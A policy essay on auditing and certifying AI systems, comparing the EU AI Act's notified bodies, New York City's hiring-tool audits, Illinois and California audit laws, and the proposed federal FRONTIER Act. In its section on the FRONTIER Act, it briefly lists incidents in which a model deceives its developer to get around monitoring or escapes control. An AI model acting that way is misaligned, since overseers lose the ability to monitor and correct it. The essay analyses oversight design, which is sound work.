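The rules for AI in products depend on laws that mostly predate the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues compared these laws and found several gaps. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even in classes that medical law treats as higher-risk. AI in those devices is therefore not classed as high-risk, so its makers don't have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, even through self-assessment. The researchers also argue that adding AI can make a product more dangerous than lawmakers assumed when they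 wrote its safety law.

The final amendments largely addressed another of their concerns. The original act let some product makers avoid an assessment of their quality management systems. The Commission's proposed amendment would have required that assessment but let some makers avoid an examination of the AI system itself. The adopted law requires an assessor to examine both the quality management system and the technical documentation, and allows further tests.

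A maker can choose any notified body and pays it for the work, which creates the same conflict of interest as in credit rating. National authorities designate notified bodies and can withdraw the designation, which provides some check on leniency. The 2026 amendments make an exception for biometric systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The maker of such a system applies to the Commission for any required outside assessment. The Commission then assigns the work to a notified body and can take it away if the body performs badly. The maker still pays, but has less power to choose a lenient assessor. This is close to what the Gujarat experiment suggests, although only a few systems are likely to qualify.

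### How a notified body missed the PIP fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants with the CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved its quality system in 1997 and audited it for years afterward. Meanwhile, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. An estimated 300,000 or more women had received PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

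TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. The auditors didn't test the implants or examine the company's business records. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud, presumably because PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

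In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in that patient's case that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. French courts reached conflicting decisions before a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

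The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now carry out an unannounced audit of each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies requires periodic audits and allows extra tests, but doesn't require unannounced audits. An AI developer could do what PIP did by submitting one version of a model and selling another. An assessor with enough access could detect this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two versions, which is easier than cutting open implants. It would be harder to detect that a developer had left unfavorable test results out of its documentation.

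The PIP case shows that years of audits can fail if the company controls what the auditor sees. It was an extreme case of deliberate fraud, so we can't infer from it how often notified bodies miss ordinary mistakes.

### The delayed timetable and the unfinished standards

The AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 and postponed them with six days to spare. It gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The main dates are now:

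| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | The EU can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements begin for Annex III systems, including hiring software |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under existing product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| August 2, 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |
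| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market |

The Omnibus moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

Other systems already on the market when the requirements begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 could keep selling the same version indefinitely. Software companies update their products often, so many will probably lose the exemption eventually. But the exemption still gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later updates as minor.

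The first of the main standards, EN 18286, is now in place. It covers the quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a clearer route to demonstrating compliance. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to July 12, 2026, and its application as a harmonized standard to October 14. However, like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 specifies how a company should organize its work. A company could follow it fully and still lack an agreed test for whether its hiring software is accurate or biased.

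In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets as drafts. The risk-management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), did not go to national members for comment until May. If the requirements applied while EN 18286 was the only standard in place, a maker of biometric systems would need a notified body, because there would be no full set of harmonized standards to follow.

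To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC let a draft that does well in the comment stage skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next edition (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A smaller group also took over the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences. Their concern seems justified, since a known error could remain in a text that companies use to show they meet the law. The Commission might catch some errors in its review, but it would also face pressure to have the standards ready by December 2027.

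### General-purpose models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in US bills. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They don't have to obtain a certificate, and notified bodies have no role.

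The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers. The obligations began in August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus left that date in place, according to the legal-technology publication ComplexDiscovery. The AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate a model, including through access to source code, and can bring in independent experts to help. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

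The Omnibus also gave the AI Office responsibility for many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which would normally include ChatGPT. In these cases inspectors may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A company that obstructs them can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. But the right of entry applies only to premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their development in the United States. The AI Office may use the information it collects under these powers only for the AI Act, so a company has less reason to fear that cooperation will supply evidence for an EU competition case.

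The AI Office can charge a company for the cost of investigating violations related to these systems. For the rest of its funding, it depends on the EU budget. The Omnibus calls for adequate resources, including enough permanent technical staff, but doesn't guarantee an amount. Even the PCAOB, which has a dedicated fee, has had its budget cut.

A scientific panel advises the AI Office. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts to the panel in June 2026. The panel can't order a developer to do anything, but it can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The AI Office can respond by evaluating the model.

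The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to making outside testing mandatory. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign.

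A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for an evaluator and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a lot, given the shortage of evaluators. The developer also chooses the evaluator. The Omnibus describes the codes as having "limited legal effect", and following one doesn't give a developer the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonized standard, but the developer can still use an approved code to show how it complies.

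### Certifying countries instead of companies

The EU can set conditions for selling AI in Europe, but it cannot make other governments supervise their own developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation of civilian frontier AI met agreed minimum standards. National regulators would still deal with the companies, so countries with leading developers would not have to give foreign inspectors access to their secrets. Countries without much technical capacity could ask the organization to monitor firms for them.

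One model for the proposal is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how governments oversee aviation but leaves them to supervise individual airlines. Another is the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly identifies countries with weak controls on money laundering and asks its members to take precautions against those with the weakest controls.

Participating countries would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export specialized chips there. After a transition period, a country might have to adopt these restrictions to keep its own certificate. International sanctions often fail because each government would prefer others to bear the cost. Under this rule, a government that stopped enforcing the restrictions would risk losing access to the other members'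 markets. The researchers suggest that a small group of countries could start and let others join later.

Import bans would be difficult to enforce. A customs officer can't see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, so the ban would depend on company records that are easy to falsify. The threat would also be weakest against the countries that matter most, such as the United States and China. If either stayed out, its trading partners might decide that losing access to its AI would hurt them more than it would hurt that country.

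Certification could also fail as it did with PIP. A government could pass good laws and show inspectors an impressive regulator, then quietly tell that regulator to leave its leading company alone. To detect this, the organization would need to examine some of the regulator's individual decisions and probably some of the companies' systems. That would revive the fears about industrial secrets that certifying countries was meant to avoid.

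## Audit laws in New York City, Illinois and California

New York City already requires an outside audit of hiring software, which the EU's AI Act mostly doesn't. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028, and in September 2026 California passed two laws on auditors. New York City's law has a poor record, and the others are too new to have one.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

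New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the software, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

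The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of candidates the tool lets through, and then calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.70. Under long-standing federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer could publish this ratio and keep using the tool, though a rejected candidate might cite it in a discrimination suit. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

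The city's rules also define the covered tools narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. An employer whose recruiters read the résumé as well as the score can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone.

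For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers in late 2023. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the employer may not use such software or may use it in a way the rules exempt. Outsiders therefore can't tell employers who are breaking the law from those it doesn't cover, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

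New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's audit law, relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work. The department had received two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city's 311 helpline had misdirected three quarters of the reviewers' test calls about hiring tools, which may help explain why there were so few complaints. Rejected applicants also rarely know that software was involved in the decision.

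A New York City employer who posts an unflattering audit gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while one who posts nothing risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the total could grow, but only if the city notices. Frontier developers should be easier to police in this respect because they are few and well known, so a missing report would be conspicuous. Their audits could still share another weakness of the city's law, which is that it sets no pass mark.

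### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out

The first two state laws on frontier developers, California's SB 53 (2025) and New York State's RAISE Act, rely on disclosure. They require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they have much of the relevant expertise. It also gives government bodies some power to verify the companies' claims. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

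Neither law requires an outside audit. A draft of SB 53 did, with a report to the attorney general and access to any materials the auditor reasonably needed, but the legislature removed the clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a July analysis, lists several other California bills that lost similar clauses, including one on companion chatbots and one on AI in health care. The committee suspected that the main obstacle was a lack of rules about who may audit and against what standard. It quoted a letter in which four business groups called the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent".

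Illinois went ahead anyway. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Apart from the audit, it closely resembles the two earlier laws, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three. Where they differed, Illinois usually chose the stricter version:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
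|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

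### The Illinois audit

The audit requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning. A covered company must retain an auditor every year starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Legislators originally planned to start in 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the later date gives the field roughly a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise.

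The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which is mainly about the frontier AI framework. Under that section, a developer has to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased models, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The developer has to follow what it wrote. The section also requires a report with each new model, regular summaries to the state about risks from internal use, and truthful statements about safety.

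The law defines catastrophic risk but sets no limit on how much of it is acceptable. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to delay a model if its testers find that the model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. The auditor can check whether the testers ran the tests, what they found and whether managers followed the rule. If the framework instead required managers to weigh the finding against the benefits of release, the auditor would check that they had weighed it. The developer could get a clean report under either framework. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has much the same limitation, although under this law the state can penalize a company for breaking its own rules.

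The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's results. The Act doesn't expressly require the developer to change auditors after some number of years. It also doesn't expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley stops accounting firms from selling many services to companies they audit. The audit report must disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest. The auditor also needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists.

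Nobody in Illinois accredits these auditors. The law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but hardly any exist for the safety of frontier models. Representative Didech, one of the bill's sponsors, was more optimistic than California's business groups, and pointed to a growing number of small specialist firms and to the large international accounting firms, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Both views could be right, because the accounting firms know how to test whether a company follows its procedures, which is most of what the Illinois law requires, but far fewer people can judge whether the tests behind those procedures are any good.

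The Illinois act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they could make an audit hard to reconstruct later. Financial auditors have to keep working papers that PCAOB inspectors can read. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or direct testing of models. An auditor might argue that some of this counts as necessary material, and the developer might disagree.

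The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must assess internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. It also describes the methods and the information reviewed, names the people who took part, and includes the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

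The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain in general terms what it removed and why. DLA Piper found no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to the full report. But the text exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some. The attorney general could presumably demand one in a lawsuit, but officials would first have to suspect a problem, and the evidence might be redacted.

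A bad report leads to a penalty only if the attorney general, who alone can enforce these duties, brings a civil action. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) confirms that these limits also apply to a developer that skips the audit, so a thorough audit could easily cost more than the fine for not having one. At its October run rate of about $81 billion, Anthropic takes in $3 million roughly every 20 minutes.

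So the law depends on other pressures. Customers, insurers and journalists will read the public version, and a developer that refused an audit would have to explain why. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly supported the bill, which suggests they at least intend to comply. Lawsuits also put pressure on developers, but they could make developers less candid. The law firm Cooley warns developers that an audit report might become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in court, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege before the first audit. That is ordinary legal advice, but if companies respond by writing less down, auditors will have less to examine.

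Illinois's emergency management agency can charge each large developer a pro rata share of its costs of running the law. This resembles the PCAOB's support fee, but unlike the PCAOB, the agency has no duty to inspect the auditors' work. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary of the act for developers, says a company could satisfy Illinois by complying with a federal regime that the agency had designated as equivalent or stricter. That regime would need to include independent audits. Congress could also preempt the state law altogether.

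### Regulatory markets and the liability shield

Illinois left the auditors unsupervised, but an older proposal makes supervising them the government's main job. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law, argued that governments can't write detailed rules fast enough for AI. Under their design:

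1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve those outcomes and apply to the government for a license.
3. AI companies must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government measures results and takes away the license of a regulator that falls short.

The private regulators would compete, so each would have a reason to find cheaper and less intrusive ways to reach the required outcome. In this design, they write the rules as well as audit.

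Clark and Hadfield would require companies to take part, whereas Dean Ball, then a policy researcher and now at OpenAI, would offer them an incentive. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed that developers could opt in to certification by a private body licensed by the government. In return, they would be protected from tort suits (claims for compensation by people who have been harmed) when the harm came from customers misusing a model. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or deceit by the developer. Ball doubted that courts, working case by case after something has gone wrong, would arrive at sensible rules for such a fast-moving technology.

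California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a broader version of this bargain. The attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The organization Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers.

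The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's hearing that April, gives a hypothetical example of what could go wrong. A developer gets certification for driving software and sells it to a company with a fleet of cars. The fleet company notices serious safety problems but deploys the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family would be unable to recover damages from either company because neither intended the death. The certifier might lose its designation but would face no other penalty under the bill.

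In the same analysis, lawyers for consumers argued that courts already let a company claim it met its duty of care by following good standards. A developer with a rigorous certificate would therefore have a decent defense without any new law, and the law's liability shield would matter most where the certifier's standards were too low.

The committee also objected that certifiers competing for clients would have an incentive to lower their standards. A shield from lawsuits strengthens that incentive because it could be worth billions of dollars to a large developer, far more than a certificate that only reassures customers. A similar problem arose with credit ratings after regulators wrote them into their rules.

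In Clark and Hadfield's design, private regulators need a government license to compete for clients, and they lose it if their clients' results are bad. A regulator that went easy on its clients would therefore risk its whole business. Clients also have some reason to avoid the most lenient regulator, since they might lose their own protection if it lost its license.

This works best where bad results show up quickly. If three licensed regulators oversaw self-driving cars, the state could compare crashes per million miles and see within a year or two whose clients were doing worse. Catastrophic risks from frontier models cannot be tracked this way, because a careless certifier and a careful one could both go ten years without a disaster, and the first bad result might be the disaster. For those risks, the government would have to inspect the certifiers' work directly, as the PCAOB does with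 auditors, and would need its own experts to do so.

The original SB 813 would have made that difficult. The attorney general had to designate at least one certifier, couldn't modify a certifier's plan, and would have learned about a certifier's independence from the certifier's audit of itself. So the bill adopted the market without much of the supervision that was supposed to keep certifiers honest. After the committee objected, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the shield to a rebuttable presumption of due care, meaning that a court would assume a developer had been careful unless the evidence showed otherwise. He also accepted conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers.

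### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

Later versions of the bill dropped the liability protection entirely. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission replaced the attorney general in the bill, and the certifiers became "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. By July 2026 the bill called for a seven-member commission to publish two levels of standards. The lower level would set out what an AI system needed to comply with state law, and the higher one would recognize systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. On August 24 the bill's author removed the commission and both levels of standards, and six days later the Senate approved the amended bill 37 to 0.

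Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. He said recent incidents showed the need for "meaningful safeguards" (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. Another California bill, the Assure Act, appeared in December 2026.

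The final law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an IVO. The agency must publish criteria on expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies an IVO assesses. An IVO may charge these companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example after misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity. This is close to accreditation, but the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require regular inspections of an IVO's work. Instead, each IVO sends the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

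SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. Only one sentence of the liability shield remains. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of", the case. Because a certificate can't block a lawsuit, developers have less reason to buy one from a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire a verifier at all.

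The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, thinks this sentence could still make audits mandatory in practice, because companies will want one in case they are sued. In a letter to McNerney the day after the August amendments, the group asked for a statement that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish fault. The final law doesn't include that statement, but it does say that failing to comply with a standard doesn't alone create liability, which partly addresses the group's concern.

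The trade group's criticism of the standards is harder to answer. With the commission gone, the agency will convene working groups to help "identify" standards. The groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law doesn't specify who makes the final choice or how a court should decide which standard applies to a particular system. Applicants also propose their own benchmarks and methods. California may therefore end up with a system like Clark and Hadfield's private regulators, each with its own approach, but without the required outcomes that were meant to hold them to a common level.

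AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. It requires the agency to open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An audit is covered only if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A research group that tests a model for dangerous capabilities at the developer's request would probably not have to register unless the test served that purpose.

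To register, auditors pay a fee and describe their services, credentials and methods, including the standards they use. Registration doesn't test their competence, and the state must say on its website that it doesn't endorse them. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the duties the law imposes on registered auditors. They can't assess their own work, such as a safety process they designed for the client, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. They must keep the documentation behind their results for ten years and tell the client what they couldn't examine, including any important gaps in access. If Illinois auditors also had to report such gaps, readers could more easily tell a thorough audit from one that a developer had obstructed.

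An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final text only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit. The field is small and frontier developers can pay far more than audit firms, so an auditor who hopes to join a developer later has a reason to please it during the audit, even without discussing a job.

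The public can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can meet many of the duties by following their profession's rules, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

Illinois will thus require audits without officially checking the auditors, while California will check auditors but SB 813 doesn't require frontier developers to hire them. A developer could choose a California IVO for its Illinois audit. But the Illinois requirement begins on the same day as California's deadline for publishing its criteria, so many of the first audits may start before there are any IVOs. Virginia may add a third approach. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation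 for third-party audits* reports that Virginia's legislature has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing law for IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

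## The FRONTIER Act: federally licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would combine the two state approaches by requiring outside assessment and licensing the assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It would make the largest frontier developers hire an independent verification organization (IVO), the kind of private assessor that California's SB 813 also provides for. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and could revoke their licenses.

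### Three tiers of developers

The bill covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. Such a company is a frontier developer, and its duties grow with its size:

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report with each new frontier model it releases, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
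| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also register with the Commerce Department, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and normally report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

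Critical safety incidents include theft of a model, loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

Consider three invented companies that have each trained a model above the threshold:

| Company | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Tier |
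|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, which sells a popular chatbot | $40 billion | $60 billion | Very large |
| Birch, which sells coding software | $900 million | $3 billion | Large |
| Cedar, which does research and sells nothing | None | $15 billion | Frontier developer only |

Cedar spends five times as much as Birch but has lighter duties, because a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. Cedar needs no framework, auditor or IVO. If it uses its model only internally, for example to speed up its research, it doesn't have to publish a report either, since that duty begins when a developer offers the model to others. It would still have to report incidents, but no outsider would be there to notice them.

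Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, strongly supports the bill but points out this loophole. He proposes counting a company as "very large" if it passes either test. Using spending alone might be simpler. Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an assessor.

Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a rich parent company could move a developer like Cedar into a higher tier. But the bill defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary", so it is unclear whether a parent that owns the developer directly would count.

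### Compliance and adequacy

The annual auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with its own framework. This requirement is close to the Illinois audit and shares much of its wording. The IVO judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough.

Suppose Alder's framework requires two days of testing for help with biological weapons, and managers must hold a model back if it scores above 80% on one test. A new model scores 74%, and Alder releases it. The auditor confirms that the tests took place and that managers followed the rule, so Alder passes the audit. An IVO would also consider whether two days is long enough and whether a model that scores 74% could already help an attacker. It might conclude that the framework is inadequate even though Alder followed it. King compares the auditor's job to checking that a student's essay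 answers the question, and the IVO's to judging whether the essay's argument is sound.

Alder would need both assessments, because each tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it. Birch would get only the audit, so it could still pass by following weak rules. The bill limits this problem by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for all frameworks and review them at least once a year.

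King's main argument for the bill is that it doesn't write today's technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. Instead, each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods. But two IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same framework, and the developer chooses which one to hire. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and how much the IVOs' conclusions could differ would depend largely on how specific those requirements were.

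### How an IVO gets and loses a license

An applicant for a license must submit a plan that covers:

- how it will measure whether a developer's safeguards are adequate
- how it will propose corrective action and check that the developer carries it out
- how it will keep its methods up to date
- which subcontractors it will use, and what qualifications the people doing the work have

The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. AI evaluation is so immature that an official who applied the second requirement literally might license nobody. Very large developers would then have no duty to hire an IVO, because that duty begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to take on the work. Officials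 would more likely interpret the requirement loosely to get the system started.

The Under Secretary must revoke a license if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, or if the IVO seriously impaired its work by departing from the plan, lost its independence, broke its other obligations or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its license if models it verified fail to reach acceptable mitigation. It can keep the license if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure happened because the developer didn't act. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report problems in writing.

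It may be hard to prove that an IVO verified an unsafe model. Disasters are too rare to reveal careless work, which is also a problem for Clark and Hadfield's private regulators. Even if a disaster happened, it wouldn't prove that the IVO was careless, since an unlikely event can happen after a sound assessment.

The financial conflict of interest would remain, because a developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it. The bill forbids developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's results, but has no equivalent rule for IVOs. It leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations, and doesn't expressly require developers to change IVOs periodically. There would also be few very large developers, so losing one client could cost an IVO much of its income.

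Two other features weaken the pressure on IVOs to be strict. The bill sets no fine for a dishonest IVO, so the main penalty is losing its license. It also protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity is broader than it needs to be. Few organizations would risk entering the business if a single disaster could bankrupt them, but a cap on damages, for instance, would have limited that risk and still left careless IVOs with something to lose. Unlike the original SB 813, the bill at least doesn't protect developers in the same way.

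The bill provides no dedicated funding for licensing and overseeing IVOs. Large developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of the registration system, so the Under Secretary, unlike the PCAOB, would depend on money Congress approves each year. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report each year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent.

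### What happens after a bad report

An IVO would have a right to a very large developer's unredacted records, its systems and its staff, as far as it reasonably needs them. The Illinois act doesn't mention systems or staff. The developer may impose narrowly tailored security rules, and the IVO must describe any material limits on its access in its report. It must report at least every six months. If it finds a weakness, the process is as follows:

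1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrective actions.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

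Sending the report to both at once makes it harder for a developer to get findings softened before the government sees them, though an IVO could still informally show its client a draft. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can also demand the full report and the evidence behind it.

An IVO that concludes new information undermines an earlier report must send a supplement within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including one that tries to reproduce earlier findings. Such repeat assessments could work like the surprise re-checks in Gujarat if a different IVO did them and developers couldn't predict when, but the bill doesn't require either condition.

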